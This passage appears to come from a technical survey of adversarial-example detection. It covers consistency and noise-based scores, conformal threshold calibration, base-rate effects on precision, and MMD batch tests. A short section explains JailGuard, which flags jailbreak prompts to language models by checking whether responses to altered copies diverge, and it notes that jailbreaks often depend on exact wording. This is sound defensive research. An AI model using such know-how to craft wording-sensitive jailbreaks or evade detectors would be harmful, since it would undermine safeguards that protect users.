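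The choice of measure also matters. A detector that only checks whether the label changes would treat the predictions (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) as the same, although their JS divergence is 0.022. Comparing entropies can miss a change of label, because (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) have the same entropy. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) avoids both problems by averaging two JS divergences: one between the predictions for an image and its mirror image, and one between the predictions for the image and a crop that keeps its central 90%. Neither change is harmless for every class. For example, a mirrored digit or word may mean something else.

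They combine this average with two other scores, one based on the overall size of the logits and one on how close the image seems to be to the decision boundary. The test used four networks on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and ten attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. The combined score had the best average AUROC among 16 detectors on every network, but those averages were only 0.62 to 0.72. A threshold low enough to catch 95% of the attacked images would also have flagged between 71% and 89% of the clean ones. High detection rates on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to larger problems.

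### Rebuilding the image

A defender can also train a network to produce the altered copy. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds an image from that list. Seldon's *Adversarial AE detection and correction on CIFAR-10*, a tutorial for an open-source library, trains an autoencoder to minimise the KL divergence between the classifier's predictions on the original and rebuilt images. Autoencoders are usually trained to match the original pixel by pixel, but this one is not penalised for pixel differences. Training uses only normal images and leaves the classifier's parameters fixed.

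The rebuilt image can therefore end up far from the original, in a region where the decision boundary has a different shape. A perturbation fitted to the boundary near the original image should have no effect there. The detection score is the same KL divergence. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system can return the prediction for the rebuilt image instead of withholding an answer. In the tutorial, this replacement raises accuracy on images perturbed by two attacks from almost zero to well over 80%. The classifier's accuracy on clean images is 93.15%.

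Some clean images also score high. If the classifier gets a clean image wrong and the autoencoder picks up features of the right class, the two predictions disagree. The tutorial therefore sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of clean images' scores. It also reports that adding a comparison at one of the classifier's hidden layers can improve the corrected predictions.

### Reading the logits under noise

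All of these detectors rely on the altered copy recovering something close to the prediction for the clean input. Adding random noise rarely achieves this. In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) found that adding noise to an adversarial image raises the probability of the true class faster than that of any other class, but never enough to make it the top prediction. They therefore measure the direction in which the noise moves the logits.

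Suppose the classifier labels the received image as class y. For every other class w, the log-odds are the logit of w minus the logit of y, which is a negative number as long as y is in the lead. The test works as follows:

1. Compute the log-odds for the received image.
2. Add random noise, compute the log-odds again and record the change. Repeat this with fresh noise and average the changes.
3. Subtract the average change for clean training images of class y, and divide by the standard deviation of those changes. Each pair of classes has its own average and standard deviation, because some pairs are easier to confuse than others.
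4. Reject the image if the result exceeds the threshold for any class w.

In the earlier example, the attacked picture has logits of 1.11 for cat and 1.78 for dog, so the log-odds of cat against dog are −0.67. Imagine that under noise the two logits average 1.40 and 1.60. The log-odds rise by 0.47, to −0.20. If noise raises this number by 0.05 on average for real dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.10, the standardised change is 4.2, a strong sign that the picture began as a cat. The label is "dog" throughout. (The figures under noise are invented.)

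Roth and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. An attack finds a precise direction that works for one image, and noise disrupts it. In their CIFAR-10 tests with perturbations of up to 8/255, the distance from an adversarial image to its original was only about 7.5% of the distance to the nearest other image in the data. When noise weakens the attack, the true class is the most likely to gain.

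They also checked whether adversarial images were simply closer to the decision boundary than natural ones, which the A²D detector of Zhao and colleagues relies on. In their data, adversarial images were farther from the nearest boundary, at an average distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27 for natural images. PGD had pushed its images well past the boundary, so a detector that counts the steps back to it would have ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

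On CIFAR-10, the test detected between 93.8% and 99.1% of PGD images on three networks, while flagging 0.2% to 1.4% of clean ones. On five ImageNet networks, with perturbations limited to 2/255, it detected at least 99.6% and flagged at most 1.9% of clean images. It did worse against Carlini and Wagner's attack, detecting 91.6% of adversarial images and flagging 4.8% of clean ones. Roth and colleagues compared their 99% detection rate with the 55% reported for feature squeezing on a similar iterative attack. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Xu and colleagues' attack changed pixel values by at most about 2/255, and Roth and colleagues found larger perturbations easier to detect. When Roth and colleagues attacked their own test with full knowledge of it, detection fell to between 71% and 81%.

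### The Decision Consistency scores

A detector that needs several predictions for each image should beat one that uses only the confidence of a single prediction. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) tests whether it does. Its Decision Consistency Framework applies six mild operators to every image. Kalita and Singh also measure how far each operator moves an image and how often it changes the predicted label. The distance is an ℓ2 distance, measured after enlarging the image to the 224 by 224 pixels that their networks take. The figures below are averages over clean CIFAR-10 images and four networks.

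| Operator | Mean ℓ2 change | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 2° | 15.2 | 9.8% |
| Brightness × 1.1 | 19.1 | 2.8% |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.01 | 2.6 | 6.1% |
| Contrast × 1.1 | 7.6 | 2.5% |
| Slight Gaussian blur | 5.5 | 9.1% |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 9.3 | 21.7% |

From the seven predictions for an image, one clean and six altered, they compute three numbers. Label stability is the share of the operators that leave the label unchanged. Confidence deviation is the average absolute change in the highest class probability. The consistency score combines them:

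consistency = ½ × stability + ½ × (1 − deviation)

Suppose the cat picture has a top probability of 0.70, and the six altered copies have top probabilities of 0.68, 0.71, 0.66, 0.69, 0.60 and 0.55. The model labels the last copy "dog" and the others "cat". Stability is 5/6, or 0.833. The changes in confidence add up to 0.33, so the deviation is 0.055, and the consistency score is 0.889.

The deviation does not depend on which class has the highest probability. If a prediction changes from 70% cat to 70% dog, the deviation is zero, and only the stability term reflects the change. Kalita and Singh tried replacing the deviation with the total variation between the two predictions, which does measure such changes, but the score improved only slightly. Changing the weights of the two terms made almost no difference.

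Their first experiments involve no attacks. They test whether a low consistency score identifies the clean images that a classifier gets wrong, and compare it with softmax confidence, the highest class probability for the unaltered image. AUROC here measures how well each score separates correct predictions from wrong ones. For convolutional networks with a newly trained final layer, it was 0.819 for consistency and 0.876 for confidence. Transformers gave 0.855 and 0.891, and networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch gave 0.904 and 0.920. Stability alone did worse than the combined score in all three groups.

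A prediction can also be stable and wrong. In one experiment, Kalita and Singh removed 98% of the bird and cat pictures from the training data. The resulting classifier recognised only 9% of the birds and cats in the test set, but it mislabelled them consistently, with a label stability of 0.82 on those two classes.

### Why a changed label depends on the margin

An inequality explains much of the result on clean images. Let u be the logits for an image and u′ the logits for its altered copy. The difference Δ = u′ − u is the logit displacement, and ‖Δ‖ is its Euclidean length. Let c be the predicted class and γ the margin. Kalita and Singh prove that an operator can change the label only if

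γ ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖

To see why, suppose the label changes. Then some other class j has caught up with c, so u′ⱼ − u′꜀ is at least zero. Before the change, c led every other class by at least γ, so u꜀ − uⱼ ≥ γ. Adding a number that is at least zero to the right-hand side keeps the inequality true:

γ ≤ (u꜀ − uⱼ) + (u′ⱼ − u′꜀) = Δⱼ − Δ꜀

The right-hand side is at most |Δⱼ| + |Δ꜀|. For any two numbers a and b, (a + b)² is at most 2(a² + b²), because the difference between the two sides is (a − b)². Therefore

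|Δⱼ| + |Δ꜀| ≤ √2 · √(Δⱼ² + Δ꜀²) ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖

The last step holds because the length of Δ also includes the movement of every other logit.

The attack from the first example moved the logits from (1.95, 0.69, 0) to (1.11, 1.78, 0), so Δ is (−0.84, 1.09, 0), with length 1.38. Multiplying this length by √2 gives 1.95, which exceeds the margin of 1.26, as the inequality requires. The factor √2 cannot be smaller, because if cat leads dog by 1 and the operator lowers cat by ½ and raises dog by ½, the two classes tie and both sides of the inequality equal 1. The converse does not hold, since an operator that adds 5 to every logit causes a large displacement but leaves the prediction unchanged.

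The proof holds for any classifier and any operator. Kalita and Singh also use the inequality to audit robustness, by certifying from the margin alone that the six operators are unlikely to change a label.

Whether an operator changes a label therefore depends on the margin and the displacement. A single pass through the classifier gives the margin, so the altered copies add only the displacements. Consistency can provide new information about errors only if, among images with the same clean logits, the displacements of misclassified images differ from those of correctly classified ones. Otherwise, the best rule based on logits, stability and deviation is no better than the best rule based on the logits alone.

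Kalita and Singh tested this by sorting the images of each experiment into ten groups with similar margins and checking whether correct predictions within a group had a smaller average displacement. Over 84 experiments, the average AUROC was 0.515, close to guessing, and it was above 0.5 in only 37 of them. Label stability did slightly better within the groups, at 0.535. Adding displacement and stability to a statistical model that already used the margin raised its AUROC by 0.003. The test is a little looser than the theory, which holds all the logits fixed rather than only the margin, but the results leave little for consistency to add on clean images. The operators displace right and wrong predictions about equally, and the predicted label changes when the margin is small.

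Averaging the predictions over flipped and slightly shifted copies of the image did help. For networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the confidence of the averaged prediction gave an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for the unaltered image. Averaging improves the estimate of the class probabilities, whereas the disagreement between copies mostly duplicates information already in the margin.

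### Noisy and attacked images

The argument for redundancy fails when noise or an attack has distorted the clean logits. Two images may then have the same logits, one because of what it depicts and the other because of the distortion. An operator that removes the distortion will change only the second image's logits.

Kalita and Singh looked for this effect in CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test images with 19 kinds of corruption. Across all 19, consistency was slightly worse than confidence at identifying errors (0.828 compared with 0.835), but on the four kinds of noise it beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11. Blur was the most useful operator on noisy images. A score from blur alone reached 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin, because a prediction that changes when blur removes some of the noise probably depended on the noise. On images that were already blurred, consistency was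 about 0.04 worse than the margin.

The benefit was largest on the noisy images, where confidence was most inflated and exceeded accuracy by 38 percentage points on average. But a defender who has never seen the corruption gets almost nothing from combining consistency with confidence. On noisy images, a model that combined the two gained 0.13 in AUROC when trained on labelled examples of the same corruption, 0.009 when trained only on clean images, and 0.002 when trained on blur, weather and digital corruptions.

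Kalita and Singh recorded their prediction about attacks before running the experiment. They attacked 14 CIFAR-10 networks with ten steps of PGD, which was not adapted to the detector, and measured how well each score separated attacked images from clean ones. An AUROC below 0.5 means attacked images looked more trustworthy than clean ones.

| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
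| Consistency, all six operators | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Label stability | 0.761 | 0.774 | 0.709 |
| Consistency, noise operator only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| Embedding drift | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

As predicted, consistency beat confidence in all 42 runs at every budget. But the gap overstates its advantage. Rejecting the most confident predictions instead would raise confidence's scores from 0.105 and 0.023 to 0.895 and 0.977, better than consistency at both budgets, although that rule misses attacks that stop at the decision boundary.

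Embedding drift did better than consistency at every attack budget. It uses the same six operators but measures how far they move the classifier's internal representation just before the final layer. Because this measurement comes before softmax, it can detect movement even when the prediction stays confident. The Mahalanobis distance needs no altered copies. It measures how far the internal representation lies from those typical of the known classes, taking their spread into account. Its performance improved as the budget grew, while that of consistency declined, probably because a stronger attack pushes the image so far into the wrong class that mild operators no longer bring it back.

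Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, which moves a typical colour value by two or three steps out of 255, failed badly on its own. At an attack budget of 8/255, it nearly always disturbed the predictions for attacked images less than those for clean ones, probably because of saturation. Roth and colleagues also use noise and succeed, but they measure the direction in which the logits move, which is still visible when the label and the top probability hardly change. Noise alone was the best of all the scores at recognising photographs of house numbers, which are unlike anything in CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.910, so a score that detects unfamiliar images can still be useless against attacks.

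Gursoy and Mansard found a similar pattern in the part of their detector that estimates how close an input is to the decision boundary. On clean images, this estimate was largely redundant with softmax confidence, but under attack it added information. Neither result covers an attacker who takes the detector into account. Kalita and Singh found that such an attacker can make the altered copies agree, but that far fewer attacks then change the label.

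### Choosing operators and counting passes

An operator is worth including if it undoes the perturbation that the defender expects. Median smoothing removes isolated pixels, and blur removes fine noise. Raising the brightness or contrast mostly rescales the perturbation along with the picture, so there is less reason to expect it to help.

Making an operator stronger can make it work less well. When Kalita and Singh increased the strength of all six operators in five stages, the AUROC for identifying errors on clean images fell from 0.903 to 0.755, because the operators began to change correct predictions. Xu and colleagues had the same problem when they rounded CIFAR-10 images to 1 bit per colour. So many clean predictions changed completely that the threshold had to be 1.9997 on a scale that ends at 2, and the detector caught 1.3% of the attacks.

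The distance between the original and altered images does not show how disruptive an operator is either. In the table of operators, JPEG compression moves an image half as far as the brightness change does but alters nearly eight times as many labels. The effect also depends on the data. On retinal scans of 28 by 28 pixels, rotation by 2° changed no pixels, while the noise operator altered 21.9% of the labels, compared with 6.1% on CIFAR-10. A defender therefore has to measure how often each operator changes a label on clean images from the actual application.

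Each operator requires another pass through the classifier, so six operators need seven passes. Kalita and Singh measured a slowdown of 8 to 15 times on a laptop graphics card, more than the number of passes alone would suggest. Xu and colleagues' best combination for CIFAR-10 needs four passes. The autoencoder detector needs two passes through the classifier and one through the autoencoder, and the log-odds test needs one initial pass plus one for each draw of noise. TriScore uses three forward passes and three short backward passes through the last part of the network, whereas the search based on the TRADES penalty computes ten full gradients.

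A defender worried about attacks like PGD has to run the extra passes on confident predictions as well as unsure ones. In the experiment above, the classifier was more confident about PGD images than about clean ones, so checking only unsure predictions would miss them. That shortcut saves passes and works for finding ordinary mistakes, which tend to have small margins. The results above also favour using the extra passes to measure changes in the logits or the internal representation rather than to count changed labels.

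### Comparing responses to altered prompts

JailGuard, a detector that Xiaoyu Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the procedure to language models. It makes several altered copies of a prompt, for instance by replacing or inserting words, collects the model's response to each, and rejects the prompt if the responses diverge too much. Its targets include jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get around a model's safety training. A jailbreak often depends on its exact wording, so the model may comply with one copy and refuse the next, whereas an ordinary question should get much the same answer however the user phrases it.

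With a language model, each copy requires generating a whole response, which takes far more computation than one pass through an image classifier. The baseline is also less steady, because a language model that picks its words at random can answer the same prompt in several ways, while a classifier normally gives the same probabilities every time it sees the same image. Some divergence therefore appears even without any alteration.

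## Setting the threshold and reading the error rates

A score becomes a detector once the defender chooses a threshold. Known attacks are a poor guide to that choice because the next attacker may use a different attack. Clean inputs are easier to collect, and split-conformal calibration uses them to set a threshold with a guaranteed limit on the false-alarm rate.

### A threshold from clean data

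Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study the method for outlier detection in general. Applied to a suspicion score, it has four steps:

1. Fix the classifier, the score and all of its settings.
2. Compute the score for n clean inputs that played no part in training the classifier or designing the score.
3. Sort these calibration scores. For a target false positive rate α, take the m-th smallest, where m is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
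4. Reject any new input that scores above it.

With 999 calibration scores and a target of 5%, m is 1,000 × 0.95 = 950, so the detector rejects any input that scores above the 950th smallest calibration score.

The guarantee assumes only that a new clean input is exchangeable with the calibration inputs, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 scores is equally likely. This holds when all the inputs are independent draws from the same source. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It exceeds the 950th smallest calibration score only if it has one of the 50 ranks from 951 to 1,000, so the probability of a false alarm is 5%. Ties can only lower this probability. For general n, the probability is at most (n + 1 − m)/(n + 1), which never exceeds α. Kalita and Singh base their label certificate on the same argument.

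The proof does not depend on how the scores are distributed, so it applies equally well to a KL divergence or a count of attack steps. It does not limit the rate of missed attacks, because an attacked input is not exchangeable with clean ones. Random scores, for example, would still give the intended false alarm rate, but the detector would catch only 5% of attacks.

The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets, and a defender has only one. Bates and colleagues give the distribution of the FPR for a single set, assuming independent inputs and no ties. With 999 scores and a 5% target, it is Beta(50, 950), which puts the FPR between about 3.7% and 6.4% for 95% of calibration sets. A defender who wants more assurance can instead reject inputs that score above the 961st smallest calibration score. The FPR then stays below 5% for about 95% of calibration sets and averages 3.9%.

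Low targets need far more data. At a target of 0.1%, the threshold is the highest of the 999 scores, and about one calibration set in seven gives an FPR more than twice the target. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) detects altered images sent to models that process both pictures and text. It targets a 2% FPR with only 100 clean images, using the plain 98% quantile of their scores as the threshold. If that means the 98th smallest score, the FPR on new images averages 3/101, or about 3%, and exceeds 4% for 23% of calibration sets. The conformal rule would use the 99th smallest, which reduces these figures to 2% and 9%.

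The 5% false-alarm rate is also an average over different kinds of clean input. If nine-tenths of the images cause false alarms 1% of the time, the remaining tenth (night photographs, say) could cause them 41% of the time. If the defender knows such groups in advance, they can calibrate a separate threshold for each.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

The practical effect of an FPR depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is adversarial, and the detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. Out of a million inputs, 100 are adversarial and the detector rejects 90 of them. It also rejects 5% of the 999,900 clean inputs, or 49,995. That is about 500 false alarms for each attack, and only 90 of the 50,085 rejections, or 0.18%, are correct.

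Lowering the FPR to 1% leaves 9,999 false alarms, or about 100 for each attack. If the TPR stayed at 90%, 0.89% of rejections would be correct. In practice, the stricter threshold would also miss more attacks.

The share of rejections that are correct is the detector's precision. If π is the share of inputs that are adversarial, known as the base rate, then

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

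With a TPR of 90%, the formula gives:

| Base rate | FPR 5% | FPR 1% | FPR 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15.4% | 47.6% | 90.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 8.3% | 47.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.18% | 0.89% | 8.3% |

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about software that searches computer logs for intrusions. Axelsson assumed a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. With a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 1 in 100,000, about two-thirds of the alarms would be correct. Lowering the TPR to 70% reduces that share only to 58%, but raising the FPR to 1 in 1,000 reduces it to about 2%. He concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor, and expected that a security officer who receives mostly false alarms would soon ignore all alarms.

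The base rate for adversarial inputs is usually unknown, and it can change suddenly when one attacker starts sending thousands of queries, so a defender has to calculate precision for several plausible rates. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 7.6% when 2% of cases were attacks, and 0.4% when 0.1% were. Precision also depends on the mix of harmless cases, which affected it as much as the base rate did in that paper.

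If inputs can be reviewed in batches, the defender can limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among rejected inputs. With n calibration scores, an input's p-value is (1 + the number of calibration scores at least as high as its own) / (n + 1). The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of N inputs, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/N, and rejects the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that this keeps the false discovery rate at or below α, on average over calibration sets, even though all the p-values depend on the same clean data.

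Rare attacks remain a problem for this procedure. With 999 calibration scores, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. When α is 10% and 10,000 inputs are tested, the procedure rejects inputs with that p-value only if there are at least 100 of them. Rejecting a single input on its own requires a p-value of 0.00001 or lower, which requires at least 99,999 clean calibration scores.

### What AUROC leaves out

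If attacks are rare, only thresholds with a very low FPR are usable. AUROC averages the TPR over every FPR from 0 to 100%, so FPRs below 1% get only a hundredth of the weight. Suppose 1% of clean images, perhaps very dark ones, score higher than any attack, and every attack scores higher than the other 99%. The AUROC is then 0.99, but the detector catches no attacks at any FPR below 1%.

The detection rates of real detectors can change almost as abruptly. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests detectors that look for jailbreaks in a language model's internal activity. For one family of jailbreaks against Llama-2, detection rose from 11.4% to 100% as the measured FPR went from 5.4% to 7.6%. On Mistral, detection of the same family ranged from 0% to 100% depending on which reference examples the detector used, while the overall AUROC stayed fairly stable.

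The same problem affects membership inference, the task of telling whether an example was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple test that is right 60% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members. The test identifies no members at an FPR of 0.1%, and it does no better than chance at any FPR below 20%. The paper recommends reporting the TPR at a fixed low FPR and the full curve of TPR against FPR on logarithmic axes, which make the low rates visible.

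It also helps to report how well the classifier and detector perform together. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports that, for a CIFAR-10 classifier and an FPR of 5%, the two together correctly handle 99.27% of PGD images and 88.70% of clean ones. The classifier alone has zero accuracy under PGD, so the 99.27% must come from the detector rejecting images.

### Scores that rank attacks backwards

A score with an AUROC far below 0.5 distinguishes attacked inputs from clean ones but ranks them in reverse order, as softmax confidence did under PGD in Kalita and Singh's experiment.

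Many out-of-distribution scores, which should flag inputs unlike the training data, have the same fault. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 that work on an already trained classifier, using attacks that targeted only the classifier. Some of the AUROCs for ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, are below. PGD and FGSM had a budget of 4/255, while DeepFool has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.

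| Score | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE (rescaled internal activations) | 0.002 | 0.663 | 0.578 |
| Energy (overall size of the logits) | 0.001 | 0.744 | 0.638 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.041 | 0.705 | 0.608 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.9995 | 0.529 | 0.492 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.952 | 0.733 | 0.651 |

The energy score rates an input as more familiar when its logits are large. PGD probably makes the logit of a wrong class unusually large, so the attacked image scores as more familiar than a real photograph. The Mahalanobis distance, which uses the internal representation instead of the logits, detects PGD almost perfectly but performs close to chance against DeepFool, which stops at the decision boundary.

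Reversing the energy score would raise its AUROC against PGD to 0.999 but lower it to 0.256 against FGSM and 0.362 against DeepFool. A defender can instead reject both very low and very high scores. With 999 calibration scores, a new clean score has 1,000 possible ranks. Rejecting scores below the 25th smallest or above the 975th smallest excludes 25 ranks at each end, so the FPR is still 5%. Energy's AUROC of 0.0012 against PGD means that, on average, only 0.12% of clean images score below an attacked one. At most 0.12/2.5, or about 5%, of attacked images can therefore score above the lowest 2.5% of clean images, so the two-sided rule would catch at least about 95% of them. An attacker who knew the rule could aim for a score between the two thresholds.

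Comparing such tables takes care because papers disagree about which group counts as "positive". Lorenz and colleagues describe their false positive rate as the share of samples wrongly accepted as normal, which here would be missed attacks.

### When calibration fails

A new camera or a different group of users can make clean inputs score higher than the calibration set did, and the guaranteed limit on false positives then no longer applies. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls* includes a simple detector that compares an image's internal representation with the average clean and attacked representations. Its precision was nearly perfect on test images from the same dataset as its training examples, but averaged about 70% on other datasets. The tests used equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so a detector with 70% precision that caught 90% of attacks would reject about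 39% of clean images, compared with a target of 2%.

When attacks are rare, the overall rejection rate is close to the FPR, so a defender can monitor the FPR without labels. With 999 calibration scores and a 5% target, 10,000 inputs should produce roughly 370 to 640 rejections. A count of 1,000 means either the data have changed or an attack is under way, and checking a sample of the rejected inputs by hand can show which. If the data have changed, the defender needs to recalibrate on recent clean inputs. Recalibrating on unchecked traffic is risky because an attacker who supplies 50 of the 999 calibration inputs, all with higher scores than the clean ones, raises the threshold to the lowest score among those 50.

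**Tuning on the test attacks.** A threshold chosen to catch a particular set of attacks will look good when tested on the same set, but the TPR falls on new attacks, even if the FPR stays on target. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) treats this as a special case of data snooping, which the researchers found at least partly in 73% of 30 papers from leading security conferences. One of the detectors of hijacked agents had a threshold intended to catch 80% of attacks, but caught 68.2% in the test. Learning the score itself from known attacks carries the same risk. When the simple detector above was trained on an older attack and tested on newer ones, its TPR on one dataset was close to zero.

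The remedy is to set the threshold on clean data and to keep some attack methods, not just some attacked images, out of development until the final test. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (2021) points out that reading the TPR at exactly 1% FPR from a test curve assumes a threshold that nobody knew beforehand. It instead applies a threshold chosen earlier and subtracts from the TPR the amount by which the FPR exceeds its target, divided by that target. A detector with a TPR of 90% and a measured FPR of 1.5%, against a target of 1%, scores 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

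Suppose a detector uses six scores, sets each score's threshold for a 5% false positive rate (FPR), and rejects an input if any score exceeds its threshold. The combined FPR is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26.5%, if the scores are independent, and 30% in the worst case. Each score looks correctly calibrated on its own, so the defender will notice the higher rate only by measuring the whole detector's FPR on fresh clean data.

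One correction is to give each score a sixth of the allowance, 0.83%. With 999 calibration inputs, each threshold is then the 992nd smallest score, and the combined FPR is at most 5% however the scores are related. This can be too strict if the scores usually rise together. The defender can avoid this by combining the scores into one number, for example by averaging, and calibrating that instead. Any weights have to be chosen on separate data, because weights chosen to reduce false alarms on the calibration set would make its scores lower than those of new clean inputs.

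## Testing a batch of inputs against a clean reference sample

A batch test checks whether a group of inputs comes from the same source as a reference sample of clean inputs. It combines weak evidence from many inputs, so it may detect an attack even if no single input scores above a detector's threshold, but its result applies only to the batch as a whole. The false alarm rate is the share of clean batches that the test rejects. Test power, the counterpart of the TPR, is the share of batches containing adversarial inputs that the test rejects.

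### Maximum mean discrepancy

A two-sample test needs a way to measure how far apart two sets of data are. The f-divergences compare probabilities, which are hard to estimate for something as complex as a photograph (though audits of privacy and unlearning do use f-divergence tests). Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs only a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel is e^(−‖x − y‖²/b²), where the bandwidth b sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. If P is the distribution of clean inputs and Q that of the batch, then

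MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

where x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ from Q. If P and Q are the same, the three averages are equal and MMD is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only in that case. The name comes from an equivalent definition: MMD is the largest gap between P and Q in the average value of any function from a class that the kernel defines.

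With n reference inputs and m batch inputs, the usual estimate averages over all pairs of different inputs:

Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)/(n(n − 1)) + Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ)/(m(m − 1)) − 2 Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)/(nm)

For example, suppose a single number describes each image. The reference images have the values 0, 1 and 2, the batch has 5, 6 and 7, and b² = 2. The similarity of two images is 0.607 if they differ by 1, 0.135 if they differ by 2 and 0.011 if they differ by 3. The average similarity is (0.607 + 0.607 + 0.135)/3 = 0.449 within each group and about 0.001 between the groups, so the estimate of MMD² is 0.449 + 0.449 − 0.003, about 0.896.

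A permutation test shows whether such a value could be due to chance:

1. Compute the statistic for the real reference sample and batch.
2. Pool all the inputs, shuffle them, and deal them into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Compute the statistic for the shuffled groups, and repeat steps 2 and 3 R times.
4. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffled values at least as high as the real one)/(R + 1). Reject the batch if this is at most α.

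If the batch is clean, the real split is like any other random split, so the probability of a false alarm is at most α. This follows from the same ranking argument that supports split-conformal calibration.

In the example, the six images can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways. Exchanging the 2 and the 5 gives the groups {0, 1, 5} and {2, 6, 7}, with an estimate of 0.072. No such exchange gives more than 0.078, and some estimates are negative. Only the real split and the same split with the group labels swapped reach 0.896, so the exact p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. With three images in each group, the test cannot reject at the 5% level, however different the groups are. With four in each group, there are 70 splits and the p-value can be as low as 0.029.

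### The first tests on adversarial inputs

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues applied MMD to this problem in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017). They argued that adversarial examples must follow a different distribution from the one the classifier learned, because otherwise the classifier would label them correctly. A consistent test will detect any such difference given enough inputs. The argument does not establish how many inputs are enough, so they measured it.

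The experiments used MNIST digits, features of Android apps from the DREBIN malware collection, and microRNA measurements from blood serum. The test applied a Gaussian kernel directly to the inputs and estimated the distribution under the null hypothesis from 10,000 random resamplings. For each sample size, the test ran 200 times at the 5% level, and an attack counted as confidently detected only if all 200 runs rejected the null hypothesis. The table gives the smallest sample that met this standard.

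| Data | FGSM | JSMA | Attack on a support vector machine | Attack on a decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 | 100 | 10 | not detected with 500 |
| DREBIN | 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| MicroRNA | 50 | 10 | not tested | 50 |

The attack that escaped changed an average of one pixel per digit. The test accepted about 95% of clean samples, as intended.

Grosse and colleagues found that running a separate test for each class cut the sample needed to detect JSMA on MNIST from 100 to 50. In their table, this gain appears only when they grouped images by original class, which a defender does not know. In the text, however, they favour grouping by predicted class.

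The batch test cannot identify which inputs are adversarial, because a single input provides almost no information about the distribution it came from. Grosse and colleagues therefore added an output class to the classifier and trained it to assign adversarial examples to that class. This method identifies individual adversarial inputs but, unlike the batch test, requires examples of attacks for training. It also lowered accuracy on clean MNIST images from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%.

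### Why the test missed attacks on photographs

The FGSM result on MNIST used a perturbation of 0.275 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, almost nine times the common CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. According to *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2020), Carlini and Wagner found in 2017 that the MMD test usually accepted adversarial images as clean. Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with six attacks and got the same result. They attributed this failure to three problems in how researchers had applied the test.

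The first is that a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels is a poor measure of similarity between images. As Roth and colleagues' measurements showed, an attack moves an image only a small part of the way to its nearest neighbour, so it barely changes the pixel distances or the kernel. Gao and colleagues instead used

k(x, y) = [(1 − c) · s(x, y) + c] · q(x, y)

where s is a Gaussian kernel on the classifier's internal representation just before the final layer, q is a Gaussian kernel on the pixels, and c is a number between 0 and 1. An attack has to change the internal representation to change the label, so s responds strongly to it. The factor q and the constant c ensure that MMD is still zero only for identical distributions.

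The second problem is choosing the bandwidth. If it is too wide, the kernel rates all images as similar, and if it is too narrow, it rates them all as different. SAMMD chooses c and both bandwidths to maximise the estimated MMD² divided by its standard deviation, which approximately maximises test power. It chooses them on one part of the data and runs the test on the rest, because a kernel chosen to exaggerate the difference between two samples would cause false alarms if tested on those same samples.

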